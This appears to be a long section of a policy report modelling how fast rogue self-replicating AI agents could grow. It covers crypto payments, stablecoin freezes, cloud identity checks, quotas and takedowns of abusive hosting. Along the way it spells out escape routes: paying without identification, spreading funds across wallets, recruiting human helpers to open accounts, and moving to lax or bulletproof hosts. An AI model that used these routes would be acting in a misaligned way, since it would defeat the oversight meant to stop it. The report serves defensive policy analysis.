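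The US GENIUS Act became law on 18 July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027. It requires stablecoin issuers to follow the anti-money-laundering rules for financial institutions and to be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions. Issuers must identify the customers who hold accounts with them, but stablecoins can then pass through many wallets, and most holders never deal with the issuer.

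In the European Union, the travel rule has applied to crypto companies' transfers of any size since 30 December 2024. From 10 July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in May 2024, will also bar crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts and require them to identify even one-off customers for transactions of €1,000 or more.

These rules apply to an agent that earns dollars on a freelance site and wants to convert them to crypto. An agent that both earns and spends stablecoins may never deal with a company that has to check its identity, though the issuer can still freeze them.

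### Payments made by agents

Two protocols published in 2025 let software pay without a person at a checkout, but they differ in who authorises the payment.

x402 came from Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, and the internet company Cloudflare. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, describes the steps. A program requests something from a server, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment and repeats its request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain. No person approves it, so there is no obvious place for a hold or a review. The signature proves that whoever has the key agreed to pay, and nothing more. Owners can declare in a public registry that an agent's address is theirs, but nobody verifies the claim and most participants don't make one.

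The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed for agents that buy on a user's behalf. According to its documentation, the user's consent takes the form of signed digital records called mandates. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. The merchant receives a mandate for the goods, and a separate payment mandate goes to the card network and the payment processor, among others. Either mandate can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

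In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The version Google released at the same time lets an agent make purchases while the user is absent, following instructions the user approved beforehand. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion framework from Mastercard and Google that ties the user to a cryptographic key, often through the login on their own device.

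So an AP2 payment depends on a person's authorization. AP2 doesn't establish that person's legal identity, but if they pay by card, the bank that issued the card has normally done so. It is less certain that anyone has checked their identity when the payment runs over x402, as in one of the documentation's samples, because no card issuer is involved. A rogue agent has nobody entitled to sign a new mandate for it. If it escaped control while holding an open mandate, it could spend at most what that mandate allowed.

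### How much do agents actually pay?

x402 is the only one of the two with public figures. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of 26 cents. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German report on a study by the analysis firm Chainalysis, more than 87% of the payments on Base, the blockchain with most of the traffic, were for ten cents or less.

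Many x402 payments are not trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. They grouped wallets that had a common source of funds and checked whether each payment left its group. In 21% of cases, the payer provably paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% of payments stayed within a linked group. Facilitators covered the network fees, so generating payments cost almost nothing, and services with more payments placed higher in public rankings.

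Ling and colleagues conclude that at most $20.3 million of the total could be independent trade, and they could trace only $187,861 to a service they identified. The other estimates are close to the $20.3 million figure. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at about $15 million, and Hodge was left with $25.6 million after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

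Most of what remains probably comes from ordinary scripts. Hodge attributes between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened volume to AI agents, and estimates their 2026 spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would rent three to seven GPUs at $48 a day each. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss agents that keep paying one service the same price. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than the $144,000 a month that a population of a hundred instances would spend on rent alone.

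The market for earning money through x402 is also small. If a rogue population captured all of the $20.3 million, it could cover $60 a day for each of about 1,200 instances. The $187,861 would support 11 instances at the same rate.

AP2 has no comparable count. Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" on its *AP2* page in July 2026.

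### What a delay does to growth

Crypto payments settle so quickly that settlement time hardly limits an agent. Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, from a company that sells payment software for agents, reports that settlement takes 200 milliseconds on Base, compared with one to three business days for an American bank transfer. Ripple claims three to five seconds for its own blockchain, according to *x402-Zahlungen* (Adrian, 2026). Wallstreet-online reports that the median time between funding a wallet and making its first x402 payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

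Holds on ordinary money matter much more. If earnings arrive D days late, today's income comes from the smaller population of D days ago. For a population that pools its money, grows at a daily rate g and loses no instances, this gives

reserve × g = daily earnings × e^(−gD) − daily cost

The left side is the money that goes into new instances each day, per existing instance. The table gives the equation's solutions for the two populations from the earlier examples. For each instance, both populations pay $48 a day in rent and keep $672 in reserve.

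| Delay | Doubling time at $60 a day | Doubling time at $144 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 days | 4.9 days |
| 3 days | 49 days | 7.6 days |
| 5 days | 56 days | 9.2 days |
| 14 days | 85 days | 16 days |
| 19 days | 101 days | 19 days |

The wait for payment on Upwork can reach 19 days if the client takes the full 14 days to review the work. That wait makes the slower population's doubling time 2.6 times as long and the faster one's nearly four times as long. The effect is larger for the faster population because it grows more during the wait, so it has to pay rent for many instances whose first earnings haven't arrived yet.

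A delay alone never stops a profitable population from growing, though, because the equation has a positive solution for g as long as earnings exceed costs and the money eventually arrives. Holds do more damage when the platform then refuses to pay. With a 19-day wait, each instance that earns $60 a day has up to $1,140 on the platform at any time, which is more than its reserve, and it could lose all of that if the platform closed the account.

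### What a freeze does

A freeze can take the reserves of many instances at once. Suppose 1,000 instances keep their reserves, $672,000 in total, in one stablecoin wallet, and the issuer freezes it. If the instances can still pay each day's rent from new income at another address, a population whose instances each earn $60 a day needs 56 days to rebuild its reserves, and one whose instances each earn $144 needs seven. Neither population adds instances while it rebuilds. A freeze every 112 days would lengthen the slower population's average doubling time from 39 days to 78, but the faster one's only from 4.9 days to 5.2. If the frozen wallet also held the next day's rent, instances on hourly machines would start to disappear within a day.

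Giving each copy its own wallet limits the damage from any one freeze, but a parent agent that funds its copies leaves a public record of the transfers. Ling and colleagues used such links to group wallets. They caution that a shared source of funds doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets, since legitimate companies also fund thousands of customers' wallets from one account. An issuer that froze every wallet with the same source of funds might block many innocent customers.

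Once a stablecoin issuer has decided to freeze an address, it can do so quickly. In one case that the compliance firm AMLBot documented in 2025, Tether, which runs the largest stablecoin, froze an address 44 minutes after the first request on the blockchain to freeze it. Finding the right address and establishing grounds to freeze it can take far longer.

How much money authorities freeze depends heavily on how soon someone reports the crime. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $848 million in fraudulent transfers, mainly through banks, and got 66% of it frozen. But the frozen money equaled only about 3.4% of the internet-crime losses victims reported that year. Two months after hackers stole about $1.4 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive said 3.8% of it was frozen.

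These figures all concern theft or fraud, where a victim has a reason to complain. Satisfied customers who bought ordinary work from a rogue population would have no such reason, so the population's money would probably be safer than the proceeds of crime. To freeze a wallet, an issuer would first have to learn that it belonged to a rogue agent, and might then need a court order or some other legal ground.

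### Does crypto remove the limit?

Qu and colleagues think crypto lets agents operate without a bank. They point to services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and to cloud companies that are beginning to accept it for servers. BlockEden.xyz reports that in May 2026 AWS introduced a tool that lets agents pay for data and software services in stablecoins. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes projects that sell inference and GPU time for their own tokens, although such projects' tokens make up only 1–2% of the crypto market's value.

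But money is useful to an agent only if sellers accept it. Ling and colleagues checked the main catalogue of x402 services in June 2026. It listed 25,163 offers on Base, but the payments would go to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, 474 responded with a working request for payment. Many of the offers are for data or software services, which don't provide the computing power an agent needs to run.

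A population that depends on a few sellers is also easy to cut off. TFTC, an outlet that favours Bitcoin, objects in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) that x402 payments rely on two companies, the issuer of USDC and Coinbase, which controls the blockchain they use. Paying in Bitcoin avoids both companies, but agents still need a seller that will accept their payments. The simulated servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse built paid in Bitcoin, but bought every new server and renewal through one marketplace. They renewed when they had less than 30 days of rent left and bought about another 30. If that marketplace had refused their payments, the whole fleet would have expired within about two months, however much Bitcoin it held.

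The second view therefore seems closer to the truth for now, at least for agents that rent GPUs. Crypto removes most of the delay but leaves the population with fewer places to rent, which limits its eventual size more than its early speed. If a tenth of the 4,900 chips in the earlier estimate of short-term supply belonged to companies that take crypto, those 490 chips could run about 2,000 agents on the 27-billion-parameter model. A population of ten agents that doubled every 4.9 days would reach that number in a little over five weeks if crowding did not slow it first. The limit would rise if more hosting companies accepted crypto.

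## Would identity checks by cloud providers slow growth?

Even if an agent can pay for a server, the hosting company can ask who the customer is. In most countries the company largely decides whether to check, because the law doesn't require it to identify everyone who rents a server. Strict checks could lengthen a population's doubling time, or even replace exponential growth with a roughly constant number of new instances per day.

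### What the law requires

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how bank-style identity checks could apply to computing power for AI, an idea that Microsoft had also raised. The main aim was to let the US government see who was training the most powerful models. But in a footnote, Egan and Heim mention a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they argue that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities.

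The scheme would rarely catch such a model. Checks would begin at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. An account renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each would take more than 350 years to spend that much. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold to spare ordinary customers, and they excluded inference.

The US Commerce Department proposed a much lower threshold in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make American cloud providers verify every foreign customer who rents a server, even for a free trial. Providers would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, but not a national identity number. If the customer is a company, they would also identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of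 it. A separate duty to report the training of large models would not affect agents that only run a model that has already been trained.

Providers would collect the same details from American customers but would not have to verify them. This leaves a serious gap that rogue agents could exploit, because an agent has no nationality and the provider would have to judge from the details on the form whether the customer was foreign. Commerce itself asked whether those details would be enough to decide.

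The proposal has stalled. In *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the law firm Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow the comment period, which closed in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the comments, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the rule as not enacted. President Trump has also revoked the 2023 order that was the legal basis for the duties on foreign resellers and training reports, but the checks at American companies rest on an order he signed in 2021.

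Later American measures focus on China's access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, had passed the House but not the Senate by mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

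A new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At four agents per chip, about 3,000 agents using the 27-billion-parameter model could run without reaching it. A rogue population also has no headquarters, so the rule might not apply to it at any size.

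The rule could still make anonymous rental harder as a side effect. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre serves restricted companies, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that data centres may need to know their customers' customers. But data centres mainly need to find out where a customer's parent company is based, which doesn't require checking that a real person opened the account.

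The main EU and UK cybersecurity laws for cloud companies cover the companies' own security and incident reporting, but impose no general duty to identify customers. The EU's NIS2 directive does require companies that register domain names to check their customers' identities. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities for many services, and Chinese clouds ask for real-name registration before renting out servers on the mainland. India has required hosting companies to record validated customer names and addresses since 2022.

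### What providers ask for

Where the law doesn't require identity checks, cloud providers mostly ask for what they need to get paid. Companies told the Commerce Department that practices varied, but that they normally required an email address and a payment method. Customers who pay by card have normally passed their bank's identity check.

The table is a rough guide, because companies differ a good deal and the same company may check customers more strictly if they want many GPUs.

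| Type of provider | What a new customer typically provides | What limits a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | Email, telephone number and card, sometimes identity documents | Few or no GPUs at first |
| GPU specialists | Email and card for small rentals, company details for large contracts | Caps on self-service, such as Verda's 144 GPUs |
| Peer-to-peer marketplaces | Email and prepaid credit | The number of machines on offer |
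| Resellers | Varies widely | The reseller's own quota |
| Hosts that take bitcoin without a name | Payment | Money and the stock of servers |

Resellers make it harder to find out who is using a server, because the large cloud provider can identify only the reseller. The Commerce Department warned that foreign resellers might not record their customers' identities, so investigators would have no identity records to obtain by court order.

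The server marketplace that Dogariu and Pouwelse imitated in their simulation requires even less from customers. It sells credit for bitcoin and returns an authentication token, which the program then uses to order servers. The token shows that the credit was paid for without identifying the buyer. If such a host had no GPUs, it could support agents that access a model through an API, but not agents that run a large model themselves.

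Quotas may matter as much as identity checks. A cloud company that lets anyone rent one GPU but makes them wait for more can slow a population's growth without knowing who is renting. This works only if the company notices when one customer opens many accounts. Egan and Heim think most providers probably look for this already, because customers have other reasons to evade the terms of service.

### From exponential to linear growth

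Suppose that five of a population's applications pass the identity checks each day, and that each new account can rent eight servers with one instance on each. The population would gain 40 instances a day, whatever its size, and take 250 days to reach 10,000. Because this growth is linear, each doubling takes longer than the last. Going from 40 instances to 80 takes one day, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 takes 125 days.

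Losses then set a ceiling. If 1% of instances disappear each day, a population of 4,000 loses 40 a day, exactly as many as it gains. It gets to 2,000 in about 69 days and approaches 4,000 without ever exceeding it. In general,

ceiling = accounts per day × instances per account / loss rate

| Accounts per day | Instances per account | Lost per day | Ceiling | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
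| 5 | 8 | none | none | 25 days |
| 5 | 8 | 1% | 4,000 | 29 days |
| 5 | 8 | 5% | 800 | never |
| 1 | 8 | 1% | 800 | never |
| 5 | 64 | 1% | 32,000 | 3 days |

Losing 1% a day would only slightly slow a population that grows exponentially by 14.3% a day, but with linear growth the same losses would stop it at 4,000. Identity checks therefore make shutdowns more effective, because the population can't replace a closed account simply by earning more.

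The bottom row shows how much growth depends on quotas. If providers raise the quotas of accounts that pay their bills on time, a population could grow quickly even if very few of its applications succeeded. Running four agents on each GPU would similarly raise the ceiling in the second row from 4,000 to 16,000.

Identity checks slow fast-growing populations far more than slow-growing ones. They have little effect on any population while it is small, when it may have too little money to use all the accounts it can get. The population that earns $144 a day per instance can afford 40 new instances a day once it has 280. Without losses or checks, it would grow from ten instances to 10,000 in about 48 days. If checks limit it to 40 new instances a day, it takes about 266 days. The population that earns $60 can't afford 40 a day until it has 2,240 instances, so the limit slows it less, and it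 reaches 10,000 in about 497 days instead of 387.

All of this assumes that the number of successful applications stays at five a day, but larger populations can make more applications. If each instance applies for an account every ten days, 2% of applications succeed and each account again allows eight instances, the population would grow exponentially at 1.6% a day, doubling every 43 days. Stricter checks that halve the success rate would lengthen the doubling time to 87 days. If the population also loses 1% a day, it would double every 116 days under the original checks but shrink under the stricter ones.

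Whether growth becomes linear depends on what the check requires. Software can create any number of email addresses, so a population of agents ten times as large can have ten times as many. If each account requires a different real person, the supply of people to pass the checks doesn't automatically grow with the number of agents.

### Stolen identities and human helpers

Some companies told the Commerce Department that its proposed rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the American technology think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and went unnoticed for a long time. ITIF doubted that the checks would have stopped the group.

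That argument works well for espionage, where a few accounts may be enough, but a growing population needs many more. At eight instances per account, 10,000 instances need 1,250 accounts. If 1% of those accounts are lost each day, the population needs another 12 or 13 a day to stay the same size. A check that stops 95% of false applications would hardly inconvenience a patient spy, but it would make a population apply 20 times, on average, for each of its many accounts.

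Evidence from finance suggests that 95% is optimistic for many companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. International standards against money laundering call for these firms, like banks, to identify their clients.

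Enforcement makes a large difference to whether companies comply. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but evasion also rose, as customers split large cash transactions into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to divide large projects among accounts in a similar way. A population of agents would not have to change its behaviour to do this, because it already runs on many small rentals.

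An agent could also find a person to open accounts in their own name. The person's documents would be genuine, so even a perfect document check would not detect the agent. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, where agents hire people for physical tasks, and warn that agents might recruit people for illegal ones. Helpers may be hard to find, though. The agents that advertised for workers on Upwork had little success, and the police could investigate a helper whose account is used for crime.

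A population might not need many helpers. If one person opened an account at each of the 34 providers in EconoTimes' sample, and each provider allowed eight servers, that person could rent 272. Thirty-seven people could then rent enough servers for 10,000 instances. Each provider would have at most 37 of these customers, all using their real names and placing small orders.

Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim recommend sharing information for this reason, but note that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They suggest that the government publish guidance on what companies may share. If the 34 providers together limited each person to eight servers in total, the same 10,000 instances would need 1,250 people instead of 37.

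### Providers that don't check

A population can avoid strict providers if enough others don't require identification. The 2024 proposal would not have applied to foreign companies or to the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. Akin Gump reports that companies feared the rule would also drive honest AI developers to providers outside the United States.

The effect on growth depends on how many chips the lax providers have. If they had a fifth of the 4,900 chips in the earlier rough estimate of short-term supply, they could host about 4,000 agents running the 27-billion-parameter model before the strict providers' checks made any difference. As with hosts that take crypto, the checks limit a population's eventual size more than its early growth.

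As Qu and colleagues argue, central control may not rule out rogue agents altogether. But a ceiling of 4,000 agents is much lower than one of 20,000, and closing more gaps in coverage would lower it further.

The United States could probably close some of these gaps without every other country's agreement. According to Egan and Heim, most cloud companies are American, and the United States strongly influences the supply of advanced chips. The November 2026 rule already uses this influence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule presumes suppliers know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. A future rule could use the same method to require identity checks for small rentals. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that Commerce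 has already made customer checks a condition of some chip exports to China.

However, export rules work slowly because they mainly affect new shipments. Small owners who rent out a few gaming cards would also be hard to supervise.

### Privacy and small customers

Checks on every server rental would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. The 2024 proposal covers ordinary virtual servers, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule would harm a wide range of companies and users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. People who publish under a repressive government have particular reason not to give their name to a hosting company. Stored identity documents can also leak, adding to the supply of stolen identities.

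Egan and Heim cite an estimate that banks and other financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Cloud companies would have fewer transactions to monitor than banks do, but small cloud companies would find the cost harder to bear than large ones. A $2 check would be about 0.3% of the $672 reserve for a GPU, but 40% of the first month's rent for a $5 server. The Commerce Department proposed exemptions for companies with good programmes against abuse, and asked whether small resellers would need more help.

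A narrower rule seems better suited to slowing rogue agents. It could require identity checks for anyone who rents an AI chip, however briefly, and exempt ordinary servers. Most website owners would be unaffected, and agents that run their own model weights would still have to pass a check. Agents that rely on an API could still rent cheap servers without one, so the useful place to check them is the company that sells access to the model.

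### Identities for agents

Providers can't refuse every customer that isn't human, because most agents that rent servers have permission to do so. Qu and colleagues mention tests that distinguish people from software, but here the provider needs to know whether someone is responsible for the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that link an agent to the person it acts for and state what it may do. A provider could then accept the agent without treating it as a person. If the agent escaped control, its user could revoke the credential, and all copies using it would lose access.

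Such credentials would slow a rogue population only if providers refused customers who had neither a credential nor a verified identity. Otherwise an agent could apply as an ordinary customer without showing its credential. Registering copies, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, depends on the same condition.

Qu and colleagues also discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's. A court could then fine an agent or freeze its funds, and the law could require the agent to carry insurance or post a bond. A bond would slow growth by raising the money needed for each copy. In the earlier example, a $672 bond per instance would double that amount, and so double the doubling time. But only agents that register would pay the bond. Qu and colleagues warn that people might also use an agent's legal personality to escape liability for the harm it causes.

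Another proposal would limit accounts without revealing names. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. Holders can prove to a website that they are real people who haven't already registered there, but different websites can't link their records. This would protect privacy much better than copies of passports, and it would make accounts scarce in the way that linear growth requires. But because cloud providers couldn't link their records, they couldn't enforce a joint limit on accounts per person, and one willing helper could still open an account with each provider.

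## How fast can hosting providers shut agents down?

Identity checks limit how many accounts a population can open, and hosting companies affect how long it keeps them. If instances survive for L days on average, the population loses about 1/L of them per day, so an average life of 50 days means a loss of about 2% per day.

A population grows only if each instance adds more than one other, on average, before it is lost. If each instance earns $60 a day and rent is $48, the population grows by 1.8% a day before losses, so instances must survive for more than 56 days on average to sustain growth. If each earns $144 a day, the population grows by 14.3% a day before losses, and the average survival time needed drops to just over seven days. In general, growth stops when the average life of an instance falls below 1.44 times the time the population would take to double without losses.

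These thresholds assume that every shutdown destroys the whole $672 reserve. An instance that keeps its savings in a wallet elsewhere and pays rent one day at a time would lose at most $48 in prepaid rent. It would earn that back in four days at the lower earnings rate and in half a day at the higher rate. Closing accounts would then slow the population's growth mainly if instances had trouble opening new ones.

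### How long abusive servers and accounts last

A host can't close an account for abuse until its own monitoring or a complaint reveals the abuse. Most published figures cover only part of the time it takes to detect abuse and close the account.

The figures on how quickly hosting companies respond to complaints are old. In 2018 abuse.ch, a Swiss project that tracks malware, began telling hosting companies which of their servers were distributing it. The project notified more than 600 companies in two months, of which 16% reacted within six hours on average and 2% within one hour (abuse.ch, 2018). According to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*, malicious sites went offline 3 days and 2.5 hours after the complaint on average, and the slowest companies took more than ten days. In 2019, Security Affairs reported that the average site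 stayed active for 8 days and 10 hours, and that Chinese networks took more than a month to react.

Registrars, the companies that register domain names, can act much faster. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied domains that criminals had registered for phishing, which uses fake websites to collect passwords. Domains stopped working an average of 61 minutes after appearing on a blocklist. Complaints made little difference, since the domains that the researchers reported to registrars lasted 70 minutes. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that registrars may already follow the blocklists. The sample leaves out the most persistent domains, because it includes only those that went offline within a month.

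*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a much longer average for phishing domains, 11.5 days from detection to deregistration. Squatted domains, which imitate the names of real websites, lasted 23 days. The average may be longer partly because it measures time until deregistration, and a registrar can suspend a domain long before deleting it.

The closest comparisons for cloud accounts are files and web addresses that criminals have misused. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that criminals use as bait. Those on object storage, a cloud service for storing large amounts of data, stayed online for six months on average. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examined web addresses that criminals hijacked after the owners had left them pointing to abandoned cloud resources. Many of these hijacks ended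 within 15 days, but more than a third lasted longer than 65 days and some lasted more than a year. They ended when the owner corrected the address, so their length reflects how quickly owners notice a problem more than how quickly cloud companies respond.

Investigations of break-ins measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade compared its copying times of 30 to 60 minutes with a median dwell time of 10 days, from the 2024 edition of a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. The median rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant (2026) links the latest rise to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, where standard monitoring often doesn't reach.

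The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. These workers are perhaps the best human comparison for an agent that sells ordinary work, because they do much of the work they are paid for, which gives employers little reason to investigate.

A median lifetime is hard to convert into a loss rate, because growth depends on the average lifetime, which a few long-lived instances can raise far above the median. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) measured how long hijacked devices stayed visible in two botnets. In Hajime the median was 5.6 hours and the average was 97 hours, while in Mozi they were 7.3 and 41 hours. If defenders found intruders at a constant rate, a median of 14 days would mean an average of 20 days. With a distribution like Hajime's, the same median would mean an average of about eight months.

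The table applies the published averages to the two example populations, again assuming that each shutdown destroys the reserve.

| Type of abuse | Average duration | Loss per day | Population earning $60 | Population earning $144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sites, after a complaint (2018) | 3.1 days | 32% | halves in 2.3 days | halves in 3.9 days |
| Malware sites, time active (2019) | 8.4 days | 12% | halves in 6.9 days | doubles in 29 days |
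| Phishing domains, detection to deregistration | 11.5 days | 8.7% | halves in 10 days | doubles in 12 days |
| Malicious PDFs on cloud storage | 6 months | 0.5% | doubles in 56 days | doubles in 5 days |

Agents that send spam or attack other computers would probably resemble the malware sites, because their victims would complain. Hosts could then stop a low-earning population and greatly slow a high-earning one. But agents that do ordinary work and pay their hosting bills would draw few complaints. They might last for months, in which case shutdowns would hardly affect growth.

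Fast shutdowns would hurt agents more than they hurt phishers. Nosyk and colleagues found that a registrar's takedown speed had almost no relation to how many malicious domains it attracted, probably because a fake website can collect valuable passwords within hours. An agent on a rented GPU needs days or weeks to earn enough to pay for a copy of itself. The study also found 70% fewer malicious domains at registrars that validated a customer's email address or telephone number before the sale. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that checks before the sale can prevent abuse that fast takedowns don't.

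### What happened after coordinated takedowns

Police and companies sometimes remove a large part of a criminal network at once. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied operations against booters, websites that sell attacks which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. More than half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and all of those sites returned, after a median of two days. The first operation reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40% for at most about six weeks.

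The sites that came back had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Suppose an agent instance that pays its rent from its earnings used to make $144 a day. If it returned after one day but lost 80% of its income because customers didn't follow it, it would make $28.80 a day, well below its rent. Agents that find their work on a large marketplace would be less likely to lose customers this way, because their clients don't have to find a new address.

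The operation against Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rent to other criminals, had a similar result. In May 2025, Microsoft, Europol and authorities in the United States and Japan seized or blocked about 2,300 domains that it used. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, Lumma's main developer said that the server was in a country where the police could not seize it, but that the police had broken in and erased its disks, including the backups. LeMagIT's *Cleptogiciels* reports that an automated shop was offering data from 95 infected computers two days after the operation, and from 406 by 29 May. The number of Trend Micro customer accounts that Lumma targeted returned to its usual level between June and July.

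Lumma's operators also changed hosts. They had hidden most of their servers behind Cloudflare, an American company, but began to use Russian data centres more, which Trend Micro thinks they may have considered less responsive to police requests. That autumn, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity fall markedly as customers moved to competing programs, then rise again from the week of 20 October. By February 2026 Lumma was operating on a large scale again, according to Infobae's *LummaStealer resurge tras su desmantelamiento* (2026). Exposing the people behind Lumma seems to have hurt it more than seizing its domains did, but a population of rogue agents may have no such people to expose.

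Police targeted StealC, one of the programs that Lumma's customers had moved to, in June 2026. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Opération Endgame*, reports that the wider operation took hundreds of servers offline and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that StealC's operators rebuilt their network and that European police took down more than 100 of its servers in November. German investigators had traced the new network to Virtualine, a hosting company that the FBI had seized in October. A German police official said that anyone who rebuilds after a police operation leaves new leads. The second operation came quickly by police standards, but it led to no arrests.

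Virtualine was a bulletproof host, a company that shelters customers from complaints and police requests. Governments can also sanction such companies. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in February 2025, and the United States sanctioned another, Aeza Group, in July. Sanctions prohibit a country's banks, network operators and equipment suppliers from dealing with the company, but they don't switch off its servers. In November 2025 the US Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used to evade the earlier sanctions.

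Bulletproof hosts would be less useful to agents that run their own models than to ordinary criminals. The Lumma malware operation could move to another country because it needs only common servers. A host sheltering these agents would need AI chips, which are scarce, and sanctions and export controls make them harder to buy.

Takedowns also miss servers that nobody has found. In *BotScan* (2026), researchers searched for servers that control botnets by contacting suspicious parts of the internet every other day for 20 days. The median server answered one attempt in ten, and new ones were still appearing on the last day. A server with a 10% chance of answering each attempt has a 35% chance of remaining hidden after ten attempts. Rogue agents might be even harder to find this way, since an agent that only sends requests doesn't have to answer any.

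### One large takedown or steady losses

If a takedown removes 90% of a population, the remaining tenth needs 3.3 doublings to restore the original size. Without other losses, that takes 16 days for the population that earns $144 a day per instance and 129 days for the one that earns $60. Removing 99% only doubles the delay, because recovery then takes 6.6 doublings.

A steady additional loss of 1% a day slows growth as much as a 90% takedown every 230 days. Police using only 90% takedowns would need one every 16 days to keep the faster population from growing. The two operations against StealC were about 140 days apart. Takedowns of 90% at that interval would nearly hold the slower population constant, but the faster one would return to its previous size more than four months before the next takedown.

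A single takedown can be enough if it leaves too few agents to sustain growth. In the cooperative model with a critical size of 463, removing 90% of 4,000 agents leaves 400, and the population then shrinks without further action. This works only if the agents depend on cooperation as the model assumes, and police would not know the critical size.

The survivors may also be harder to remove than the instances that police found. Suppose some instances earning $144 run on hosts that shut them down after ten days on average, and others on hosts that take 50 days. The first group doubles every 16 days and the second every 5.6. If police reach only the first group, the survivors make up a 90% loss in 19 days instead of 54. Operators can also move to slower hosts on purpose, as Lumma's did when they switched to Russian data centres.

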